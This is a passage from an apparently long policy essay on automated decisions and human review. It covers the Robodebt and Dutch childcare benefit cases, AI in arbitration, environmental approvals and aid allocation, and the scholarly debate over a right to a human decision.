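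A strict reading of the rule on delegation might forbid the AAA's system, because drafting the reasons is part of deciding. But judges have long let clerks prepare drafts, and few people think the clerk decided the case. The difference may be that a judge usually discusses the case with the clerk before the clerk starts drafting. It also matters that the parties in the AAA's cases know the system prepares a draft and have agreed to this.

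The parties in LaPaglia v Valve had made no such agreement. John LaPaglia, a customer of the video game company Valve, lost an arbitration against it in January 2025, and that April he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He alleged that the arbitrator had handed the decision to ChatGPT. As evidence, he cited facts in the award that did not come from the record, how quickly the arbitrator issued it after a long hearing, and the arbitrator's story about using ChatGPT to write a short article. His lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked like the work of AI, and the reply was yes.

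Most of this evidence is weak. Language models are poor at recognising their own writing, and human arbitrators also hurry and make factual mistakes. The legal argument is stronger. American courts can set aside an award when arbitrators exceed their powers, and LaPaglia argued that people who agree to arbitration agree to a decision by the person they appointed. If an arbitrator secretly let someone else decide, few courts would hesitate to set aside the award. But a losing party can seldom find out whether this happened. A duty to disclose the use of AI, supported by logs, would therefore protect losing parties better than a ban on delegation that nobody can check.

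### Consent to a decision without a person

Companies already agree to let formulas settle matters between them. The foundry's contract could excuse late deliveries for a week after the river gauge passes four metres, and software could apply that clause on its own. Nobody would object, because the foundry could still go to court if the gauge broke. Two companies could go further and agree to accept whatever an AI decided about the quality of a batch, as they might accept an expert's valuation. If one refused to pay, the other would have to sue for breach of contract, and a judge would examine the agreement.

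An award by software alone would be different, because the parties would be asking the state to enforce it with hardly any review. France's rule for domestic arbitration forbids such awards even if the parties agree to them. The US Federal Arbitration Act does not require an arbitrator to be human, and supporters can argue that companies free to settle a dispute by tossing a coin should also be free to use software. But the act lets courts set awards aside for corruption, partiality or refusal to hear evidence, and these grounds imply a decision-maker who can be honest and can listen. A court could hold that the parties made a valid contract and still refuse to treat the software's decision as an award.

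Individuals in the EU cannot consent to quite as much. Under Article 22, the pattern maker can agree to let software decide first, but she keeps the right to have a person step in afterwards.

For a small company, the greater difficulty is whether its consent is real. The foundry depends on the manufacturer, so it would sign almost any standard terms, and it probably would not know how often the software errs in disputes like its own. Under EU consumer law, if a consumer agrees before a dispute arises to an out-of-court procedure that would take away the right to sue, the agreement is not binding. Extending that rule to small suppliers would let the foundry choose an AI arbitrator after the dispute had started, when it could compare the fee with the sum at stake.

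Without such a rule, the consent itself could be automatic. The two companies' purchasing agents might agree on an order for 500 housings and include, among the standard terms, a clause that sends every dispute to software. Under the rules on automated contracting, the clause could bind the foundry even if its owner had never seen it. Requiring a person to sign that one clause would delay Saturday's order until Monday at worst, and only the first time.

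## Decisions that affect communities and the environment

The neighbours of the manufacturer's new plant have no contract to rely on. Human review is also weaker when a decision affects a group, because the harm can look small in each file even when the total is large.

Suppose the river beside the site carries 1,000 litres a second in a dry August, and its fish need at least 850. The manufacturer applies to take 20. Screening software calculates that this is 2% of the flow and marks the effect as minor, and the official who reads the application agrees. But nine other firms already have permits of the same size, and together the ten would take 200 litres a second, leaving too little for the fish. Ten careful officials could each approve one of these permits without misjudging the application, so someone has to check the combined withdrawals from the river to catch the problem.

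People affected as a group also find it harder to complain, and future residents and wildlife can't complain at all. A farmer who loses 3% of his crop can't easily tell whether the plant, the weather or his neighbour's pump is to blame, and the loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't help him, because it covers only decisions about an individual.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

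Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how one faulty rule can harm a large group through separate decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits, and demanded the money back. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office could tell the department only what employers had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The software divided that sum evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

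A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job in December and earns nothing for the other half. She then claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight and truthfully reports no income. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200.

| A$ per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
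| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | 200 | 200 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 400 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the 10% penalty that the scheme could add. She owes nothing, because averaging gives the correct yearly income of A$26,000 but assigns half of it to months when she had no income. The mistake also works only against her. Averaging implies that she should have received A$200 a fortnight while she was working, but she made no claim then and nobody will offer her the money.

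The error would not have occurred if her employer had reported paying her only from July to December, because the software would then have averaged her pay over those months alone. But employers only had to give the financial year. Even with exact dates, averaging fails for anyone whose hours vary. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the public inquiry into the scheme, adds that students were especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

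### The checks that Robodebt removed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces much of the report's overview, which describes how the department worked before the scheme.

The department had already been comparing tax data with benefit records. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more exact pay details. In the hypothetical case, a phone call to the worker would have quickly shown that she had lost her job in December.

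Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the officers' work. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as its officers used to review in a year. Recipients now had to disprove the figure themselves. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had said to keep them for six months. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

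Many people never made contact. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% did, and some letters went to addresses people had left years before. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but weren't warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone in the online system. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

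The commission found that this use of averaging broke social security law and often gave wrong results. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese, the prime minister at the time, quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the commission called the removal of human intervention "a key factor in the harm it did". The article also reports that the debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and that the commission was confident there had been other such deaths.

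Robodebt needed more than a human in the loop. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff did the work that software later took over, but they still used the tax data to raise a debt whenever someone failed to reply. An officer who must apply the averaging rule will reach the same A$5,200 as the software, only more slowly. The old checks worked because officers looked for facts that the tax data lacked and could drop a case when they found them.

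### Reviewing cases without stopping the scheme

From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, reviewed Robodebt debts one at a time and set some aside because averaged income could not prove them. The department generally accepted these rulings without appealing, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. A successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and the department kept sending letters to other people under the same rule.

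More senior officials had better chances to stop it. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and decided that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. Oversight of a whole system therefore depends on honest information as much as review of a single case does.

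The scheme stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly after the government's chief legal adviser advised that parts of the process were unlawful. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the government's total bill for repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, including a further A$475 million that still needed court approval when it was announced. Published counts of the people affected range from about 400,000 to 526,000, partly because some are based on debt notices and others on people who received compensation.

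Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations concern groups as well as individuals. It wanted the government to consult advocacy organisations before changing the benefits system, consult frontline staff on new programmes, and bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Tribunal members saw only the people who appealed, but an auditor who compared a few hundred debts based on averaged income with real payslips would probably have found the error within weeks.

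Legislation has been slow. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the government had asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies. In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill while it consults on its own safeguards, according to a report she republished, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Chaney claims that staff have little capacity to override new assessment tools in aged care and disability support.

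Terry Carney, a legal scholar who had ruled against averaging as a tribunal member, is sceptical for a different reason. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he says he thinks the reforms protect individual rights better than before and have some untested promise against systemic harm, but do little about its structural causes. Robodebt supports his view, because its budget savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. A right to ask for an officer would have threatened those savings, which were the reason for having the scheme.

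### Dutch families and unexplained scores

The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, kept officials in the process. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for their risk of being inaccurate. An official then had to review the flagged applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that the official received no information about why an application had a high score, and that the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often.

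An official might open the file of a mother with two children and irregular childcare hours. If the official knew that the mother's nationality had raised the score, she could discount it. Without that information, she knows only that the file was flagged as suspicious, so she looks for something wrong, and many ordinary files contain a missing signature or a late payment. She is in the loop and may have full authority to clear the family, but she lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

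The model also learned from experience, and Amnesty says this created a discriminatory loop. Such a loop can start even if every reviewer is accurate. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and both groups make mistakes in 5% of applications. Officials review 400 families from the first group and find 20 mistakes, and review 100 from the second and find 5. A model that learns from these totals without adjusting for the number of families checked will treat the first group as four times as risky and flag even more of its families. All 25 findings are correct, so someone would have to compare the groups to discover the problem, because rereading those files would not reveal it.

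The model was only one part of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used, and officials and courts long interpreted the law so strictly that a small error could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. Showing reviewers better explanations would not have changed that interpretation.

By March 2026, 69,000 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised over 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Parents had received more than 40,000 euros on average after a full assessment. About 9,000 were still waiting for a commission that examines further losses. At the commission's pace, the last of them would have to wait another 15 years, so the government asked them to choose a faster route.

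The harm also extended to people who had never applied for benefits. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of one victim. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld about 200,000 euros from their mother over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. The court accepted that the benefit rules protect the parent who applies and not her children, but it relied on the duty to weigh children's interests in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, because the state could have foreseen that the debts would affect the whole family.

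The court treated the family as exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, three members of parliament have put questions to the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). A similar argument could matter to the foundry's thirty workers, who are also missing from the file, but they would need a legal duty that protects them in particular.

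### Where software enters environmental decisions

A company that wants to build a plant, mine or road usually needs a permit, and for a large project it also has to assess the effects on nature and neighbours. Software can help at several stages, such as checking whether an application is complete and whether the project needs a full assessment. If it wrongly finds that no full assessment is needed, the project may never be examined more closely.

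Language models can also draft parts of the assessment from maps, surveys and earlier reports. A draft might plausibly describe a typical wetland but leave out a rare orchid that grows at the site. An official who checks the draft against the documents it cites won't find the orchid if none of them mentions it, so she would have to visit the site or ask a botanist.

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In April 2025, a presidential memorandum directed agencies to use technology more in these reviews. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, has developed PermitAI, a set of tools that helps staff search past reviews and sort public comments. Searching seems fairly safe, since an official can open the document and see whether it contains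 what she needs, but sorting is harder to check.

A controversial project can attract tens of thousands of comments, and an official who spent two minutes on each of 30,000 would need 1,000 hours. The British government is developing a similar tool, Consult, which extracts themes from consultation responses and shows them to policymakers on dashboards. Yorke's *Beyond Accuracy*, the experiment in which GPT-4o sorted parliamentary questions by topic, suggests that the results of such tools can depend on how they are set up. Across the eight set-ups, 24.3% of the questions received different labels. The same five topics were always the most common, but the two largest swapped places under three of the set-ups.

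If comments on a new plant follow the same pattern as those questions, officials could rely on the software to identify traffic and water as people's main worries, but not to determine which of the two worries them more. Small topics need the most care, because one letter from a farmer who knows where the otters breed can matter more than 5,000 copies of the same email. A dashboard that ranks themes by volume would list the otters last or omit them. Officials should read the smallest groups of comments in full, along with any the software couldn't classify.

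### A proposal to speed up Australian approvals

Australian ministers said in August 2025 that they wanted to pilot AI to simplify and speed up environmental assessments, according to HSF Kramer's *Can artificial intelligence improve planning*. In March 2026 the Minerals Council of Australia, which represents mining companies, asked the government for A$13 million to trial AI that would help companies prepare applications and help officials decide them, according to a Guardian report quoted by Pam (2026) in *Using AI to speed up Australia’s environmental approvals risks ‘robodebt-style’ failures*.

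According to the website of AI CERTs, a training company, the council expects the average assessment to fall from 3.8 years to 2.0, which would add a total of A$51 billion to the economy. Federal officers would still make the decisions. These are a lobby group's forecasts, reported second-hand, and they depend on how much of the 3.8 years software can shorten. If companies spend half of that time surveying wildlife and revising their plans, even an instant government decision would leave 1.9 years.

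Using AI in approvals also has independent support. *Approved*, by the Australian economic think tank CEDA, argues that AI and data can transform approvals, and sets out a blueprint for regulators. Delays harm wind farm and housing projects as well as mines, because they all need permits.

The Biodiversity Council, an expert group founded by 11 universities, opposes automating environmental approvals. Its statement *Robodebt for the environment* (2026) argues that the law is too vague and the data too limited. A third of Australia's threatened species have never been monitored, and the records of most others are poor. Human assessors fill the gaps by calling experts who hold unpublished data, and they know that a survey from before a bushfire may be worthless. The council also argues that past approvals would be bad training data because they failed to protect nature, and a model trained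 on them would repeat their mistakes faster.

The comparison with Robodebt is partly fair. Robodebt issued debts with hardly any human involvement, whereas the mining proposal keeps officers in charge. The council fears that officers would approve the software's output without properly checking it, which is possible if the trial's success is measured in months saved. But Robodebt's central fault was a rule that contradicted the law, and nobody has shown that the proposed tools would contain such a rule.

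The two sides also agree on some points. Hugh Possingham, a member of the council, accepts that AI could speed up first drafts based on standard material, provided that a trained officer reviews them and makes the scientific assessment. He adds that only people who can do an assessment themselves can review one critically. If software writes every first draft, new officers will have few chances to learn how. Possingham would rather spend the A$13 million on clearer rules and more staff. In *Robodebt for the environment?* (Lindenmayer, 2026), another member of the council warns that faster approvals could entrench flawed laws.

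### Duties that presuppose people

Some legal duties could not be met without people, even if a model wrote excellent assessments. English courts, for example, require a public body that consults people to do so while it can still change its plans, to give them enough information and time to respond, and to consider their answers conscientiously. EU law on impact assessments requires early and effective participation, and the authority has to take the results into account and publish its main reasons. Software can translate the documents and sort the replies, but someone with the power to change the plans must still consider what people wrote.

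Ministers rely on staff summaries instead of reading every letter themselves, and courts accept this as long as the summary contains what matters. In Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend (1986), Australia's High Court ruled against a minister whose briefing had left out a mining company's submissions about a proposed grant of land. The court would presumably have ruled the same way if software had written the briefing. A minister who relies on an automated summary therefore needs some way to find out what it has left out.

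A decision may also have no legal effect unless a person made it. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the tax office then asked for the interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive it. The dissenting judge thought the law had to adapt to automated decisions. The case shows that a rule requiring a human decision can hurt the person it seems to protect, because a public body may refuse to honour a promise in a letter generated by its own software.

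Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to be consulted than most neighbours. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, says that states should consult them in good faith, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. Consent is free if it is given without pressure or bribes, and informed if the people giving it have received an understandable account of the likely effects. The declaration isn't binding in itself, and states disagree about whether it gives communities a veto. Australian law mostly gives holders of native title a right to negotiate over mining but no right to refuse it.

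A dispute in Western Australia shows how little a later remedy may restore. Fortescue, a mining company, built iron ore mines on the land of the Yindjibarndi people without their consent and has produced ore there since 2013. Gokce (2026) reports in *Australian firm fined $108M for illegal mining on Indigenous group's land* that in May 2026, after almost two decades of legal conflict, a court ordered the company to pay them A$150 million. The Yindjibarndi had asked for A$1.8 billion for losses including damage to sacred sites, and one elder called the award "peanuts". No software was involved, but faster approvals would make it easier to reach the same position sooner.

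Communities also need time to decide whether to consent, and software can't shorten it. A community may need to bring together families who live hundreds of kilometres apart, or wait until a period of mourning has ended. If a permit office has a two-year target, these meetings become the slowest step and officials will be tempted to shorten them. Australia is rewriting its environmental standards. By August 2026 it had finished consulting on a standard for community engagement but was still developing the one for First Nations, according to Allens' *Federal environmental reform* (2026). Australia would be sensible to settle that standard before setting any target for AI-assisted approvals.

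### Whether an official can speak for a community

An official who reviews a decision can provide some of what a community would contribute. She can check the water figures, ask for a missing survey and notice that nine other firms use the same river. Fish and future residents cannot take part, so only officials and campaigners can speak for them. The official may also be fairer than a public meeting, where retired landowners often have more time to speak than shift workers.

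A human reviewer can't supply knowledge that only local people have. In 2013 a minister in Western Australia gave the mining company Rio Tinto permission to damage rock shelters at Juukan Gorge, which people had used for some 46,000 years. Excavations the next year revealed how important the site was, but state law provided no way to reconsider the permission. In 2020 the company blew up the shelters against the traditional owners' wishes. A person had made the decision and acted within the law, but the owners had no way to stop the blast after they and the archaeologists had learned more.

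An official cannot consent on someone else's behalf. Even if she correctly predicts that a farmer would accept 10,000 euros for his lost water, he has not agreed to it, and he might have asked for a different pipe route instead. This lack of consent is part of the objection to the legitimacy of automated decisions, but it applies equally to decisions made entirely by officials. Adding a human reviewer makes it more likely that someone will notice an error, but it does not give the community a say.

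The Biodiversity Council asked how AI would consult Elders about cultural sites. Supporters of the mining proposal could answer that it doesn't have to, because software that drafts the routine chapters would free officers to travel to meet the Elders. That would be an improvement if the agency keeps the officers instead of cutting their posts once the drafts take less time. Before the trial begins, the agency could commit to keeping them.

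Communities can also be divided, and consulting "the community" may mean hearing only from whoever is easiest to reach. The declaration partly addresses this by referring to a people's own institutions, which lets them decide who speaks for them. A town beside the new plant often has no such institution except its council, which may care more about the jobs than about harm to the river. Officials then have to seek out the people who would be harmed, such as farmers downstream in the next district.

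### Aid that people cannot refuse

People who receive humanitarian aid have even less power than the farmer. They have no contract with the aid agency and no vote over it, and they can seldom go to a competitor. Affected communities often rely on a small group of agencies, which they trust because the agencies claim to be neutral, according to *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report for the digital rights organisation Access Now. The report draws on 70 interviews across the humanitarian, public, private and academic sectors.

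Coppi finds that aid agencies are slow to adopt AI formally, but that they still acquire algorithmic tools through updates and add-ons to products they already use. Suppose an agency buys a database to list refugee households. Two years later, an update adds a "vulnerability score", and busy staff start sorting the list by it. Nobody decided to adopt a scoring system, so nobody asked how often the score is wrong or who would review it. A one-time purchasing decision based mainly on price doesn't account for later changes to the product. Coppi recommends that agencies treat any external system, especially one they can't audit, as though it might contain algorithmic tools.

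A wrong score is hard to contest in these conditions. If the agency has food for 6,000 of 10,000 households, a widow ranked 6,200th gets nothing. She may not know a score exists, may not read the language of the complaint form, and may fear that complaining will harm her next application. Her neighbours can often see that the ranking is wrong, for example because they know the phone registered in her name belongs to a cousin. A committee of residents could check the list before the agency uses it, though its members can favour their own relatives, so their work needs checking too.

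The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of five independent experts, published a report in 2025 on how states and companies buy and deploy AI. The report applies the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which have called since 2011 for companies to consult people they may harm and to provide or support ways to complain. The focus on buying is useful because an agency that uses someone else's software gets only the records, explanations and overrides that its contract provides. Before signing, the agency can ask for notice of any new scoring feature and the right to switch it off.

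Coppi thinks aid organisations could best reduce the risk by developing their own systems with open-source software and trusted suppliers, but admits that most agencies can't afford this in the near future. One cheaper safeguard is to let a household that already receives food keep its ration until a person has heard its complaint. Some families would receive a month's food they didn't strictly need, but households with wrong scores would not go hungry while they waited for a reply.

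## The arguments for and against mandatory human judgement

An aid agency can promise families that a person will hear their complaints, and a manufacturer can promise its suppliers the same. It is harder to decide whether the law should require them to do so. A mandate here means a legal rule that a decision with serious effects cannot stand until a person has judged the individual case. Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to such a rule, and scholars call the underlying entitlement the right to a human decision.

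Some of the arguments depend on whether people, software or the two together make fewer mistakes, so new systems or better-trained reviewers could invalidate them. Others would apply even if the pump manufacturer's software never misjudged a supplier, because they concern who answers for a decision, what reasons the foundry deserves and who may exercise public power.

### Facts that the software lacks

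Supporters of a mandate usually begin with the limits of data. Software works from a fixed set of inputs, and sooner or later something outside that set matters. A person can notice it, so they argue that a person should review the decision before it harms anyone. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues against such a right but opens with a case that favours it. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

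Huq answers that if the software lacks a relevant fact, the agency should improve its data, which helps everyone in Taylor's position, whereas correcting her file alone may delay that improvement. If the law lists the relevant facts in advance, as a speed limit does, a fact outside the list can't change the result. Huq also argues that the right to a reviewer would attract people whose refusals were correct. Huq calls them Elizabeth Taylors and says a reviewer has no easy way of telling them from the Catherines.

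Better data would deal with common circumstances. The manufacturer could add flood warnings to its ratings, but next year's late deliveries may come from a strike at a port or a fire at the firm that sells the foundry its sand. Each may happen only once, and a phone call would reveal either. Huq's point about closed rules is correct, but it doesn't apply to a contract that excuses delays for good cause. As evidence that human judgement can introduce new errors, he cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate by overriding them. However, the hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had spoken to the callers, did recognise false scores.

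This argument therefore supports a duty to ask the foundry what happened more than a duty to look at its rating. Better software could also defeat the argument, because an AI agent that asked the foundry about the six late deliveries and checked the answer against road closures would learn about the flood too.

### Inconsistent people

Opponents reply that human judgement is less reliable than the mandate assumes. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, and "bias" for an average error in one direction. The two combine in a simple way:

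average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose several purchasing officers estimate a foundry's risk of insolvency. Their estimates are 5 percentage points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The mean squared error is 25 + 144 = 169, so training that removed the bias completely would still leave 144. This remaining scatter, or noise, is also harder to see than bias because it shows up only when several people judge the same case. The book describes an insurance company where two underwriters who priced the same risk typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%.

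*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared an algorithm with New York judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. However, some judges released more people than others despite having similar caseloads. The researchers therefore took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, simulated jailing those the algorithm rated riskiest until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge, and checked whether the algorithm or the stricter judge prevented more offences. In their simulation, the algorithm could have reduced offences, chiefly failures to return to court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing offences.

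American sentencing illustrates a risk of adding discretion to a formula. Federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines until 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Huq cites a study which found that differences between judges then doubled, so a defendant who happened to be assigned a harsh judge could get six months more. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. But he concedes that a difference between sentences isn't a fault in itself, because judging it requires a view of what punishment is for.

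Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that arguments based on human failings underrate the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. In the bail case, a judge might release a riskier defendant because she is the only carer of a small child. Under an algorithm that ranks people by risk, that release would be a mistake. The objection is fair, but anyone who relies on it should say which considerations matter, because otherwise it can be used to excuse any inconsistency.

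Organisations can also reduce noise without removing people. If four officers estimate the foundry's risk independently and the manufacturer takes the average, the noise term falls from 144 to 36 and the total error from 169 to 61. Consistency also has a drawback when many companies buy the same software. If five buyers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound foundry, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject it is one in 100,000. That chance rises to one in ten if they share one rating system with the same 10% error rate.

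### The cost of waiting

Review also takes time that the person affected may not have. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that Nevada planned to use AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, with the aim of cutting the work on each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A worker who has lost her job and can't pay the rent may reasonably prefer a fast decision with a small risk of error to a careful one in four months.

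A mandate could avoid much of the delay by requiring human judgement only for refusals. German law already lets insurers settle a claim by software alone if the claimant gets what they asked for. Huq objects to one-sided review because undeserving applicants who win on review take benefits that needier people could have had. That objection depends on whether the budget is fixed. An insurer that pays one claim can still pay the next, but when an aid agency has too little food for everyone, automatically approving some households means automatically refusing others, so the agency has to review the whole list.

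### Who answers for the decision

Someone should be answerable for a decision that ruins a business, however accurate the software usually is. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control its behaviour. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't in principle predict what it will do, so he argued that it would be unfair to hold them responsible. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. Mandatory human judgement seems to close the gap by having a person make each decision.

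Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four responsibility gaps. At the manufacturer, there may be nobody who deserves blame for the foundry's loss (culpability), and the officer may be unable to explain her decision to the owner (moral accountability). If the manufacturer were a public body, citizens might also get no explanation from it (public accountability). The engineers and managers may not see it as their job to prevent the next such loss (active responsibility). A signature on each notice at best helps with blame. It doesn't make the engineers more careful, and could make them less careful if they assume the officer will catch their mistakes.

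Matthias also concludes too quickly that nobody is to blame for outputs that nobody could predict. A dog's owner can't predict when an untrained dog will bite, but he can foresee that it may, so he is responsible for letting it loose. The manufacturer likewise knew that some ratings would be wrong when it chose to block every supplier below 40. Some philosophers now argue that such cases involve too many responsible people rather than too few. If they are right, the foundry's difficulty is getting any of those people to respond.

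In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of meaningful human control that doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Its tracking condition requires the system as a whole, including its staff, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. Its tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects. A supplier system that ends contracts without taking floods into account fails the tracking condition even if an officer signs every notice. A system might meet both conditions without anyone approving individual decisions if it postpones its decision whenever a supplier reports an emergency and its director knows its weaknesses and accepts responsibility for them.

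A company could quickly satisfy a rule requiring a person's signature, but it would have to redesign its system to meet the theory's tracking condition. The theory is also much harder for a court to apply, which is one practical reason why legislators prefer to require a person's involvement.

### Reviewers as scapegoats and as cover

Putting a person in an automated process can place responsibility on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

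One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but managers had ignored recurrent trouble with the filters, and designers had given the control room misleading information.

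Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. This case is less clear, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and people are likely to become inattentive when their job is to watch a machine work correctly for hours.

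Requiring human review only makes reviewers easier to blame unless the law also protects them. It could do so by giving them authority and time, and by making the organisation liable for decisions they had no real chance to correct.

Green (2021) takes the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect. The policies nevertheless reassure the public, so agencies adopt algorithms they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agencies and their vendors can blame the reviewer. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) gives one of his reasons why oversight fails, which is that overseers have many cases and little time.

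In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score whose method the vendor kept secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores, as long as they were warned about them and the score did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion thus helped make a secret method acceptable, although nobody had shown that judges could tell a good score from a bad one.

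Supporters of a mandate can reply that abolishing it would leave the bad system in place with no reviewer. They are right when an organisation would use the software anyway. The manufacturer needs no public approval to rate its suppliers, so even a weak reviewer might occasionally save a foundry. Green's objection applies best to public bodies, which have to justify a new system to a court, a parliament or the press. Their most persuasive argument is often that "a human makes the final decision".

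### Reasons from someone who can be persuaded

One argument for mandatory human judgement is that even an accurate decision may wrong someone if nobody listens to her. On this view, a person who loses her livelihood is owed reasons, and her answer to them must have some chance of changing the result. This requires a human decision-maker because software can produce an explanation but cannot be persuaded by her reply.

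Huq points out that governments take many important decisions without giving reasons. For example, police officers stop people in the street and the US Supreme Court refuses to hear most cases without explaining why. He also argues that an algorithm does have reasons behind it, which people supplied earlier when they chose its purpose, data and inputs. Neither point fully answers the claim. That officials often fail to explain themselves doesn't show that they owe no explanation, and Huq himself treats existing practice as only a rough guide. Reasons fixed at the design stage were also settled before the foundry had said anything.

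Language models create a newer difficulty for supporters of mandatory human judgement. The foundry could write to an AI reviewer, which might accept the evidence about the flood and restore the contract. If being persuaded means changing the result in response to a good argument, software can now sometimes be persuaded. Supporters would have to say what else they want from a reviewer, perhaps the ability to imagine losing a business or to feel ashamed of having treated the owner unfairly.

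Suppose the software is right. The foundry is unreliable, there was no flood, and the manufacturer is entitled to end the contract. The foundry's owner could still want a person to tell him so and to consider giving him another three months. Huq replies that, by definition, nobody has a right to mercy. He adds that human decisions can be humiliating, since a welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a hurried stranger who dislikes her. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, a review of Huq's article for The Regulatory Review, legal scholar Cary Coglianese observes that eBay customers whose disputes go through its fully automated procedure are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute.

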